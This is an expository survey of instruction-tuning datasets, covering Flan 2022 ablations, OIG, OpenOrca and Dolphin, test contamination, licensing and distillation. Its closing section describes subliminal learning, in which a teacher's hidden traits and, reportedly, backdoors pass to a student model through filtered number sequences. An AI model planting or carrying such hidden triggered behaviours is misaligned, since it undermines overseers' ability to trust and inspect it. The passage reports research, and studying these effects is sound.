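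Super-Natural Instructions supplies about 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks in Flan 2022. If every task had an equal share of the training, 85% would come from this collection, but its share in the Flan 2022 mixture is 25%. Another 46% goes to Flan 2021 together with the dialogue and programming data, and 28% goes to the parts of P3 that Flan 2021 lacks. The remaining one or two percent goes to chain of thought.

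To choose these weights, the team started from an equal mix of sources, which scored 47.3% on MMLU, and left out one source at a time. Leaving out P3 lowered the score by 2.6 points, and leaving out Flan 2021 lowered it by 1.6. No other omission lowered it by more than half a point. The team then set the final weights by judgement.

### What each technique contributes

Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on the full collection, on versions with one technique removed, and on each of the older collections. Each cell of the table gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score, in percent. The held-in column gives the average score on validation questions from eight question-answering and inference datasets that are also in the training data.

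| Training data | Held-in | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| … without chain of thought | 73.3 / 73.2 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| … without input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| … without balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
| … without few-shot prompts | 72.5 / 62.2 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |
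| P3 | 70.5 / 62.8 | 46.1 / 34.1 | 26.0 / 30.8 |
| Flan 2021 | 68.4 / 56.3 | 41.4 / 34.8 | 28.1 / 28.3 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50.3 / 42.2 | 35.6 / 31.1 | 10.4 / 15.6 |

Removing input inversion lowered zero-shot MMLU by 8.6 points, more than any other change, but did not lower scores on the held-in tasks. The loss is surprisingly large, because if the ablation removed only the inversions that the team had added, then changing only the dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data took Flan 2022 below P3, which it contains almost in full. The benefit of balancing is also uncertain. It is 4.9 points in this table, but in the experiment that left out one source at a time, the final weights beat equal weights by only 0.8 points.

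Chain-of-thought data was a small share of the mix, but leaving it out lowered the average on five reasoning datasets from 35.8% to 28.8% and the score on BIG-Bench Hard with chain-of-thought prompts from 33.9% to 18.2%.

Much of Flan 2022's lead in few-shot tests comes from training on few-shot prompts. On MMLU it beats the next-best collection, Flan 2021, by 17.6 points, but the lead shrinks to 3.9 points when those prompts are left out of training. Its 4.2-point zero-shot lead over P3 is a fairer measure of what the merged data adds.

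Flan 2022 scored lower than Flan 2021 on zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard, 26.2% to 28.1%, although Longpre and colleagues wrote in Google's announcement that the new collection did better on every benchmark they tested. They also wrote that training on a mix of prompt formats improves results in every format, but the version of Flan 2022 without few-shot prompts beat the full collection on zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard and, by 3.1 points, on the zero-shot reasoning datasets. The 1.9-point gap between Flan 2021 and Flan 2022 may be only weak evidence for either collection, because scores on BIG-Bench Hard varied widely. Three of the four ablated versions of Flan 2022 scored between 15% and 18%, far below both P3 and Flan 2021, even though they train on most of the same data as the full collection.

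The 3-billion-parameter model also beat OPT-IML-Max, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta that scored 49.1% on zero-shot MMLU. Longpre and colleagues estimate that Flan 2022 includes 94% of the tasks used to train OPT-IML-Max. They suspect the smaller model did better because of Flan 2022's mix of prompt formats and its varied templates, which differ in details such as the separators between examples and whether the answer options appear. They did not test the templates separately, and the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

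Flan-T5, the family of T5 models trained on Flan 2022, is also a better starting point than plain T5 for fine-tuning on a single task. It reached higher scores in fewer training steps. On some tasks with little training data, Flan-T5 scored higher with no further training than T5 did after fine-tuning on the task.

### More tasks

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of the number of tasks by training five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8 to 800 tasks and on the whole collection. Every subset included the held-in tasks, so any fall in held-in scores had to come from the other tasks in the training mix.

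Scores on held-in tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. Scores on MMLU, the held-out test, rose log-linearly, so each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points. Only the smallest model's MMLU score peaked before the full collection was used.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues had found the same pattern with their own tasks. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with 128 training tasks and 54.3 with its standard training set of 757, a gain of a little over two points per doubling. They also found that more training tasks can partly make up for a smaller model, since T5-Large, with about a quarter as many parameters, scored 48.0 when trained on all 757.

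Because growth is log-linear, each further gain takes more new tasks than the last. At two points per doubling, going from 1,800 tasks to 3,600 would take as much new material as all of Flan 2022 and gain two points. Longpre and colleagues also warn that the source of the tasks matters, because a model may gain little from more tasks from one source.

### Why tuning hurt small models in one study and helped in another

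Wei and colleagues tuned Google models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. On held-out task clusters, tuning improved the two largest models (68 and 137 billion) and worsened the three smaller ones (8 billion or fewer). The researchers suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks uses up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left over to learn to follow instructions in general.

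The T5 results make it hard to accept, as a general rule, that instruction tuning uses up a small model's capacity. If 40 tasks filled a model of 8 billion parameters, 1,800 should be far too many for T5-Base, which has about 250 million, yet its MMLU score kept improving up to the full collection. Held-in scores did decline after 200 tasks, which looks like a capacity limit, but those scores measure performance on tasks in the training data, whereas FLAN's small models got worse at new tasks.

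The T0 team proposed two other explanations when they reported gains at 3 billion parameters. One is that T0 started from a different kind of model, T5, which has an encoder that reads the whole prompt in both directions and a separate decoder that writes the answer. T5 was also trained first to fill in missing stretches of text and only later to predict the next token. Google's models had only a decoder and were trained only on next-token prediction.

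Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, tested how much the starting model matters. They pretrained six combinations of architecture and objective on 168 billion tokens each, then tuned them on T0's data. The decoder-only models had 5 billion parameters and those with an encoder had 11 billion. Decoder-only models trained on next-token prediction did best before tuning, but models pretrained to fill in gaps did best afterward. So the starting model affects how much a collection helps, and T5 was a good choice. The change in ranking still doesn't explain why tuning would make a model worse.

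The T0 team's other explanation is that P3's templates are more varied than FLAN's. In the later comparison, a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on Flan 2021 scored 41.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and beat the P3-trained version on zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard. FLAN's data and templates evidently don't ruin a small model if the model is T5.

The two studies also prompted their untuned models differently, which the T0 team does not list as a difference. They compared T0 with its base model on the same prompts, written as instructions that the base model had never learned to follow. In FLAN's main results, the untuned model got GPT-3's prompts, which suit a model that continues text. When that model was asked in plain words to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". If the experiment on model size also used GPT-3's prompts, FLAN's small models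 had to beat a much stronger baseline than T0 did.

The choice of tests may also have contributed. FLAN's experiment on model size covered inference, closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning. The commonsense tests mostly involve finding the most likely continuation of a text, and instruction tuning did little for such tasks even with the largest model. The starting model and the choice of baseline therefore seem more likely causes than a lack of capacity. Neither team tuned Google's 8-billion-parameter model on P3 and tested it before and after on the same prompts, though doing so would have settled much of the dispute.

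### What "held out" means with 1,800 tasks

MMLU would not count as unseen for a model trained on Flan 2022 under FLAN's rule. Wei and colleagues put ARC, a set of school science questions, in their closed-book cluster, and a model tested on that cluster could not be trained on any dataset in it. Flan 2022 includes ARC and a set of middle-school science exams. MMLU also consists of exam questions, some on high-school science. Longpre and colleagues use a weaker standard, which counts a test as held out if its own questions are not in the training data.

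Super-NaturalInstructions contains tasks made from MMLU, and Longpre and colleagues had to remove them before training. A developer who trains on the original collection and wants to test on MMLU has to remove those tasks too.

The weaker standard affects some conclusions more than others. Flan 2021 and P3 also include ARC, so having exam questions cannot by itself explain Flan 2022's lead over them. Super-Natural Instructions' score of 35.6% is poor evidence of how much its tasks teach. T0 did badly on the collection's long definitions, and a model trained on those definitions did badly on MMLU, as one would expect if much of each score reflected familiarity with the format. OPT-IML also reports that adding more of the collection did little for held-out tasks, which it connects with the collection's unusual format.

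The scaling curve has a similar problem. A larger random subset covers more kinds of task, but it is also more likely to include several sets of exam questions. The rise in MMLU scores could come from general skill at following instructions or from practice with questions like those in the test. Repeating the experiment without multiple-choice exams in the training data would distinguish between these explanations, which the original experiment doesn't do.

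Holding a task out of instruction tuning doesn't remove it from the pretraining data. Wei and colleagues searched FLAN's pretraining text for runs of about 13 words from their test items, then compared scores on the items without a match to scores on all items. Some datasets overlapped almost completely, but mainly because the web text contained the passages that the questions are about. Among the other datasets, the model scored more than 1% lower on unmatched items only for PIQA and ReCoRD. Both ask for the best continuation of a text, so a model already trained on the complete sentence has an advantage.

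### Flan data since 2023

Flan data was still in use in 2025, both in the base-model training of Olmo 3 and in controlled experiments. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) draws three training sets from the OpenOrca project's hosted copy of Flan 2021 and labels them knowledge (226,575 examples), reasoning (92,770) and comprehension (208,605). The reasoning set consists entirely of ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande and PIQA, all of which researchers also use to test models.

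## OIG: 43 million instructions gathered from 30 sources

By 2023, collectors could build on existing collections instead of starting from single datasets. The Open Instruction Generalist (OIG) has about 43 million instructions from 30 sources, including P3, Natural Instructions and Flan. Volunteers at LAION, a non-profit that publishes open training data, released it with two companies, Ontocord and Together, on 10 March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT came out. In *The OIG Dataset*, Nguyen, Suri and colleagues (2023) present OIG as a step towards equal access to chatbot technology. They hoped to expand it to 1 trillion tokens, enough to pretrain a model on instructions alone.

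### Mostly older collections

About 75% of OIG comes from academic datasets. Nguyen and colleagues admit that the answers in this part may be short and the tasks artificial. The remaining 25% covers requests people more often make of a chatbot, such as how-to questions, basic Python, stories and essays. The table groups some of the sources by type.

| Material | Sources include |
| --- | --- |
| Academic collections | P3, Natural Instructions, Flan |
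| Questions and summaries | Natural Questions, SQuAD 2.0, Multi-News, summaries of Reddit posts |
| Dialogue | SODA (conversations written by a model), debates in the Canadian parliament |
| Code and databases | The Python part of xP3, questions paired with SQL queries |
| Mathematics | GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MathQA |
| Writing | Essays from the web, classical poems, plot summaries, screenplays, snippets from the Books3 collection of books |
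| Gap-filling | Web text with missing words or passages to restore |

The team describes OIG as almost purely synthetic, because programs and language models turned existing text into dialogue. The team also recast the dataset's poems as songs, in what it calls a very rudimentary attempt.

Some records probably appear more than once. GSM8K is in two of the 30 components, and the Flan component links to Google's code for Flan 2022, which already contains most of P3 and Natural Instructions. When OIG was released, the team still had to remove duplicates and uninformative instructions and anonymize personal information in the web text.

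The non-academic part has much longer answers. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 44 instruction collections in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) and found that OIG's answers average 595 characters, compared with 128 for Flan. But they counted only 26 datasets and 9.2 million dialogues in OIG, less than a quarter of the release, so their average probably leaves out the big academic collections.

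### Could two rounds of fine-tuning replace human feedback?

ChatGPT's developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. LAION was already gathering such feedback for another project, Open Assistant. According to that project's documentation, *Supervised Datasets*, RLHF appears to be the main ingredient of a useful assistant, but existing supervised data might help.

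OIG's developers proposed replacing RLHF with two training steps. The first continues pretraining a base model on a large instruction set of average quality, such as OIG, and the second fine-tunes it on a small, high-quality set. They built OIG-small-chip2 for the second step. LAION's *Open Instruction Generalist*, the project's description, gives its size as about 200,000 examples.

The small set was checked more than the large one. A language model wrote most of its Python functions, and the team verified that the code ran. Two 20-billion-parameter models wrote factual questions and answers, and automatic checks removed those that looked poor or inaccurate. Other examples teach a model to ask for more information when a request is unclear. The team also took exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, and kept only those rated 0 to 2 on a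 harm scale that runs to 4. Anthropic had published this data alongside its human-feedback data, so the recipe uses some of the human work behind RLHF without including an RLHF stage.

The main model trained on OIG was Together's GPT-NeoXT-Chat-Base-20B, a fine-tuned version of GPT-NeoX, an open base model with 20 billion parameters. Together's *Announcing OpenChatKit* (2023) reports that the fine-tuned model scored higher than the base model on HELM, Stanford's benchmark suite, especially in question answering, extraction and classification. Academic datasets contain the most examples of these tasks, and Together marked the HELM tests whose data was also in the fine-tuning corpus.

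Together also listed the model's weaknesses. It invented facts, repeated itself, had trouble when the user changed the subject, and didn't produce long creative text such as essays or stories. OIG contains both, but three-quarters of it is academic data. BLOOMZ had also learned from xP3 to be brief.

Beating an untuned base model is weak evidence that two rounds of fine-tuning can replace RLHF. A proper test would compare three versions of one base model: one tuned on OIG and then on the small set, one tuned on the small set alone, and one trained with RLHF. Together's model isn't a clean example of any of these. OIG-small-chip2 is one of OIG's 30 components, so the model was trained on the good data mixed in with the rest, and the announcement describes no separate second stage. According to Together's model card, *GPT-NeoXT-Chat-Base-20B*, version 0.16 was also tuned further on a small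 amount of user feedback.

Three months later Together dropped the large first stage of training on tens of millions of average instructions. Together's *RedPajama 7B now available, instruct model outperforms all open 7B models* (2023) describes a chat model tuned on two much smaller human-written sets, Dolly and the Open Assistant data. Together gives their licences as the reason for the choice and does not call OIG a failure. Together again fine-tuned the model on example answers, without RLHF.

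For safety, the project relied partly on a separate model that labels what users write. Ontocord released OIG-moderation, a dataset for training such a classifier. The first version had 66,000 examples and the second 134,000, drawn from sources such as toxic online comments and synthetic messages about depression. The company Together used the first version to train a 6-billion-parameter model that sorts each message into five categories, from "casual" to "needs intervention". The chatbot refuses only messages in the last category. Because the classifier is separate, a chatbot's operator can decide what to block without retraining the chatbot, for example allowing sexual content but not requests for personal data.

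### Checking an answer by masking a word

Much of OIG's new material came from language models, which make mistakes, so the team tried a filter that checks the text with other models. The filter hides a small share of the words, and a model such as BERT or T5 fills each gap using the text on both sides. There is no penalty if the model restores the original word. If it picks a different word, a natural language inference model compares the two versions and estimates, in both directions, the probability that one entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the other.

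The team published two examples, both based on the sentence "The big dog barked at the fluffy black cat." In one, the second model replaces "fluffy" with "small". In the other, the original says that a llama barked, and the second model replaces "llama" with "dog". The inference model gave these probabilities, in percent:

| Change | Direction | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
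| fluffy → small | Original to refilled | 13.09 | 79.04 | 7.87 |
| fluffy → small | Refilled to original | 0.15 | 99.75 | 0.11 |
| llama → dog | Original to refilled | 1.83 | 3.73 | 94.43 |
| llama → dog | Refilled to original | 0.11 | 1.82 | 98.06 |

For each direction, the score adds entailment and neutral and subtracts contradiction. It then averages the two directions and divides by 100. The three probabilities always add up to 100, so the formula simplifies:

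$$S = \frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{(e_1+n_1-c_1)+(e_2+n_2-c_2)}{2} = 1-\frac{c_1+c_2}{100}$$

Here $e$, $n$ and $c$ are the three probabilities, and the subscripts mark the two directions. Scores can range from −1 to 1. The fluffy cat scores 1 − 0.0798 = 0.92, and the barking llama scores about −0.925, which the team gives as −0.93.

In the simplified formula, only contradiction affects the score. A replacement that changes the meaning doesn't affect it if both versions could be true, which is sensible because a cat can be both small and fluffy. But the score measures agreement with the second model, which can be wrong. Suppose an answer correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the second model fills the gap with "Sydney". The correct answer gets a low score because the two versions contradict each other. If the answer had wrongly said "Sydney", the second model would have filled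 in the same word and the error would have passed.

The team also tried a model trained to spot replaced words and a check for dialogues that contradict themselves. The model found wrong names in a test set with reasonable accuracy. At release, the team had published only a small filtered sample and described the work as unfinished, so we can infer little from these filters about the quality of the 43 million instructions.

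### Inherited test questions

OIG inherited any test questions left in its component datasets. It took Natural Instructions directly from the original source. The Flan team had removed the MMLU tasks from the Super-Natural version, but OIG's release post doesn't mention removing them. If OIG kept those tasks, it contains MMLU questions that Flan 2022 leaves out.

Nguyen and colleagues write that OIG-small-chip2 has about 9,000 GSM8K problems, but they also write that GSM8K consists of 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, so the training problems alone can't account for the 9,000. A separate conversion of GSM8K into instructions shows one way test problems can get into training data. The *Dataset Card for grade-school-math-instructions* lists 8,792 examples, the size of the whole dataset, in a single split labelled "train". A developer who trusts that label could unknowingly train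 on all 1,319 test problems.

OIG's count is close to the same total, but it is rounded, so it isn't enough to show that the developers included the test problems. They might instead have added rewritten versions of training problems. Comparing OIG's file with the test set would show whether it contains the test problems.

The other 7,500 problems are the benchmark's training data. When HankN asked about training on such data in *Noob question*, a thread on the forum of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the organizers replied that it isn't contamination as long as the training and test questions are not nearly identical. Such training still gives a model practice that others may lack.

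Together later dealt with both problems in a different dataset, drawn from P3 and Natural Instructions. For every HELM validation example, it retrieved the 100 most similar training examples and looked for shared runs of ten words. If a match came from the same task as the HELM example, Together removed the entire task. If the two used the same Wikipedia article but asked different questions, it kept the task at this stage. It then deleted every remaining example that shared a ten-word run with any HELM validation example.

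This removed 137 of 1,069 tasks (about 13%) and 5.2 million of 93.3 million examples (about 6%). The resulting 7-billion-parameter model still beat open models of its size on HELM by 2 to 9 points, so exact copies of the validation examples don't explain its lead. Removing whole tasks also reduces the advantage a model gets from training on similar examples.

### Inherited licences

OIG's parts also have different terms of use, so the label "Apache 2.0" describes only part of what a user downloads. LAION's volunteers released their own work under that licence, which permits commercial use. The Wikipedia text has a share-alike licence, so adaptations must carry the same licence. For web text, the team relies on fair use, an exception in US copyright law. OIG also includes Unnatural Instructions, a dataset generated with an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to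 develop competing models.

The Data Provenance Initiative found that this problem is common. Its auditors traced 1,858 datasets in the 44 collections back to their sources and looked for a licence that the makers had given to the data itself. The hosting site Hugging Face listed no licence for 69% of the datasets, which the auditors reduced to about 31%. For 27%, Hugging Face's entry was looser than the terms the auditors found, sometimes because it listed no licence for data that had restrictions. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a dataset's code for a licence on its data.

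About 23% of the datasets allow only non-commercial or academic use. The auditors include datasets covered by OpenAI's terms in this group, although they note that those terms may not bind people who didn't generate the data themselves. If a collector picked 30 of the audited datasets at random, the chance that none was restricted would be less than 1 in 2,000. About 30% of the datasets have share-alike terms, which conflict when two datasets require different licences for the combined work. Collectors frequently overwrite these terms, sometimes with looser ones.

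The audit is less useful for tracing test questions, because the auditors removed datasets related to MMLU and BIG-bench before publishing. This protects people who download data through their tool, but it also hides which of the original collections contained those datasets.

### MixtureVitae tries again with permissive sources

Two years after leading the OIG release, Huu Nguyen returned to the licence problem in *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), which describes a pretraining dataset of 211 billion tokens with three tiers of legal risk. The safest tier is public-domain text and text with explicit open licences. The second is code from repositories with permissive licences, where individual files may still have other terms. The third is government material, some of which the team uses on fair-use grounds. The team includes synthetic instructions only if both the starting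 text and the model that generated them have permissive licences. It doesn't promise that the dataset is free of legal risk and advises users to consult a lawyer.

P3 and Flan reappear here, now as pretraining data, together with GSM8K's training split, which the paper names explicitly. In a comparison with 100 billion training tokens, the model solved 47% of GSM8K's test problems with the instruction and mathematics data and 3% without it. The data didn't improve the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. That score was 14% with the data and 19% without it.

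Nguyen and colleagues also searched the dataset for overlap with their tests. Only 0.09% of documents matched MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but 169 of the 500 MBPP problems had a match in the training data. Many test problems can therefore appear in the training data even when few documents match the test. The team removed the matched problems and rescored its largest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its MBPP score stayed at 38%. On GSM8K, 84 of the 1,319 problems had a match, and removing them raised the score from 53% to 54%.

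The team concludes that leaked test questions do not explain its results. The evidence for this is good for copied questions, but the search would miss reworded ones. The mathematics data also includes MetaMathQA, whose makers rewrote GSM8K's training problems in many ways, so part of the rise from 3% to 47% must come from practice on problems very similar to those in the test.

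## OpenOrca and Dolphin: a stronger model answers the Flan questions again

Most of Flan's answers are labels or short phrases. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft described Orca, a model trained on explanations GPT-4 wrote in answer to Flan's questions. Open-source developers then rebuilt the data as two public collections, OpenOrca and Dolphin. Hartford announced the second in *Dolphin*, explaining that Microsoft might never release its own data. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) used OpenOrca to train their Tülu 2 models and described it as Flan data with model-written explanations added.

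### From a label to an explanation

To make a training pair, the developers take a question from Flan and put a system message in front of it. A system message is text that tells a model how to behave before it reads the user's request, and here it asks for an explanation. They send both to the teacher model and use its reply as the answer in place of Flan's label. The table shows the difference for an invented item.

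| | Flan | With a teacher model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System message | None | Explain your reasoning, then answer. |
| Question | The bakery closes at noon on Sundays. Is it open at three on Sunday afternoon? Yes or no? | The same |
| Text the student learns to write | No | The bakery closes at noon on Sundays. Three o'clock is after noon, so the shop is already shut. The answer is no. |

If each word counts as one token and the end marker as another, the loss has 2 terms in the first case and 23 in the second. A student trained on the label has to compute the answer before it outputs its first word. When the explanation is included, "no" comes after "the shop is already shut", so that token is easy to predict and most of the loss comes from the steps that lead to it.

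Hartford's team followed the Orca paper's choice of Flan items and its mix of system messages. Dolphin has about 1 million Flan items with answers from GPT-4 and, after the team removed many duplicates, about 3.5 million with answers from GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The GPT-4 part includes all 75,000 of Flan's chain-of-thought items, which make up about 7.5% of it, a much larger share than in the Flan 2022 mixture. The team also deleted refusals and other answers it considered evasive or biased, so that users could add their own rules about what a model should decline.

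Hartford announced the data before the models were ready, so the post has no test results. Ivison and colleagues used 30,000 of OpenOrca's GPT-4 answers, which made up about 9% of their training mix. Compared with their previous mix, the new one raised average scores by 13% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one. They also changed several other datasets, so OpenOrca's own effect is unclear. Scores on GSM8K fell at all three model sizes, for example from 53% to 46% at 13 billion parameters. The team thinks this is because the new mix has fewer chain-of-thought items, which include GSM8K's training problems.

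OpenOrca can inherit any test question in Flan even if the answer is new, so overlap checks compare prompts, not answers. Ivison and colleagues had the same problem with another dataset, UltraFeedback, which used prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the tests they used to evaluate models. They left TruthfulQA out of every comparison that involved a model trained on UltraFeedback.

### When the teacher is wrong

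If GPT-4 had replied that the bakery is open at three, the student would have learned to write that. Unlike questions in a log of chatbot conversations, each Flan question still has its original label, so a collector can extract the teacher's final answer and discard the pair if it doesn't match the label. Hartford's post doesn't mention such a check.

Label filtering works for classification and arithmetic, but not for summaries or translations, where many answers are acceptable. If a label is wrong, the filter discards correct answers and keeps wrong ones that match the label. The filter also keeps answers that are right by chance. If a teacher model reliably answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and picks at random on the rest, about 90% of its answers pass. About one in nine of those is a random pick, which may come with bad reasoning. If a test question has leaked into the data,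 the filter keeps it only with an answer that matches its label.

The filter's importance is less obvious than it seems. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, collected long reasoning traces on mathematics problems and checked the final answers against the reference solutions. They trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 traces with correct answers and another on about as many with wrong answers. They also damaged the correct traces in various ways. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

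| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None (the starting model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct traces, 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Correct traces, all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct traces, all steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct traces, reasoning deleted and only the written-up solution kept | 49.5 |

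Training on traces with wrong answers still produced two-thirds of the gain. *Shape of Thought* (2025) suggests this is because a trace with a wrong final answer may still have many correct steps. The last row shows that training on explanation-style answers, without the false starts and corrections that led to them, made this model worse at hard mathematics. But the model could already explain its answers before training, so the result doesn't show that explanations are useless to a base model that can't.

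*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of filtering a teacher's answers, including having another model verify them. None was clearly better than keeping every answer. On mathematics data, training on the verified half of the answers gave an average score of 40.0, while training on a random half gave 41.6. These filters relied on models' judgements or on agreement between answers, so the experiment is weaker evidence about filtering with labels.

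Neither result covers much of Flan. A closed-book question, such as who wrote a certain novel, has a one-fact answer, so if the teacher gets it wrong, its response may contain no correct steps to learn from. Checking the teacher's answers to such questions against the labels still seems worth the small effort.

### Does the student learn more than style?

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) raised an early objection to this kind of training in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. Their data included about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a dataset comparing people with ChatGPT, and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

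About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues were surprised by how good the answers looked, so they also ran automatic tests. The models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more ChatGPT data didn't.

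The researchers attribute the contradiction to the models' style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also used one 13% of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily take a confident, well-organized answer for a correct one.

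Narrow imitation worked much better. The team took ten questions from the Natural Questions validation set and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar questions with short answers. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Model | Untuned | Trained on broad ChatGPT data | Trained on 6,000 targeted questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
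| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

With 6,000 examples, the larger model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. It probably didn't learn many new facts about Wikipedia from so few questions. The test counts only exact matches, so a model that has learned from ChatGPT to reply in full sentences loses points even when it knows the answer. Practice in giving answers of a few words raises its score. The researchers suspect that the conversational data conflicts with what the benchmarks require.

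They didn't test OpenOrca, so their results don't settle how well it works. The collection is broad, but its questions come from benchmark datasets, so in this respect it resembles the 6,000 targeted questions more than the chat logs. It would therefore probably raise scores on similar benchmarks without bringing the student close to GPT-4 on everything else.

### Distillation since 2023

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher's outputs. It became a standard way to build small reasoning models after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model that learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek then trained smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. These students did better than small models that DeepSeek had trained directly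 with reinforcement learning.

Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solely on 1.2 million of a teacher model's answers to questions in mathematics, programming and science. Its average score over 12 benchmarks rose from 24.0 to 55.3. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition that the team had not used in its design decisions, accuracy rose from 8% to 53%. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

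Li and colleagues raised their 32-billion-parameter model from 5 to 17 correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 by training it on only 17,000 traces. The model probably already had most of the ability it needed, since so few examples can hardly have taught it the mathematics, and learned from the traces to try an approach, check it and start again. Gudibande and colleagues similarly saw fine-tuning as a way to draw out abilities that come mainly from pretraining.

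The later results contradict their pessimism about imitation, but not most of their evidence. The new students started from much better models, and Qwen's developers had reported using instruction data in pretraining. The training data also targeted the kinds of problem in the tests, an approach that had already worked in 2023. The 2023 experiments didn't show how much a student can gain from seeing the teacher's reasoning. Some companies now hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary of it, but Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, found that students trained on such summaries still picked up some of the teacher's ability.

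Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, measured how much reasoning adds. They had one teacher model answer the same 1.3 million general prompts twice, with its reasoning mode off and then on, and trained Qwen base models of five sizes on each set of answers. The table gives average scores for three of the sizes, first after training on ordinary answers and then after training on answers with reasoning.

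| Tests | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 14 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General, multiple choice | 49.6 → 43.5 | 72.0 → 75.6 | 82.3 → 90.4 |
| General, free answer | 24.9 → 41.3 | 52.2 → 64.7 | 66.1 → 74.2 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 28.6 → 29.9 | 60.3 → 70.9 | 76.2 → 90.9 |
| Mathematics, free answer | 17.7 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 55.4 | 53.6 → 74.7 |

The gains extend beyond mathematics to general tests, but reasoning answers are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary ones and so take more computation. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers was about as accurate as a 3-billion-parameter one trained on reasoning, and took a fifth of the computation to train. Training on a narrow set of prompts can also make small models much worse at other tasks. When the prompts were all mathematical, reasoning answers cut the smallest model's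 score on general free-answer tests from 31.8 to 8.2, while the largest model lost less than two points.

Stronger models often don't give better answers to learn from, although OpenOrca's developers assumed they would. Guha and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter QwQ was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored 23 points higher on one of the science tests. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports the same for tasks in which a model works on a computer over many steps. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model tested but the worst teacher. A model trained on its answers scored about five points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than one trained on answers from the weaker GLM 4.7.

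Guha and colleagues also found that collecting 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, or better. This makes checking the questions more important. They removed items that closely resembled their tests, but if a search like this misses a test question, the student model trains on it 16 times, each time with a worked answer.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

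A teacher's answers can also pass on preferences that a reader wouldn't find in them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system message tells the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They train a student on the rest without the system message. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student names the cat much more often than it did before this training.

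The original finding applied only when the teacher and the student shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a reason. A system message about cats acts roughly like a fixed shift in the model's internal activations, which slightly changes which numbers the model is likely to produce. A copy of the same model can predict those numbers better if its activations shift the same way, so training pushes them in that direction, and the copy becomes fond of cats too. In a different model, the same shift is less useful for predicting the numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers have also passed on capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) this way.

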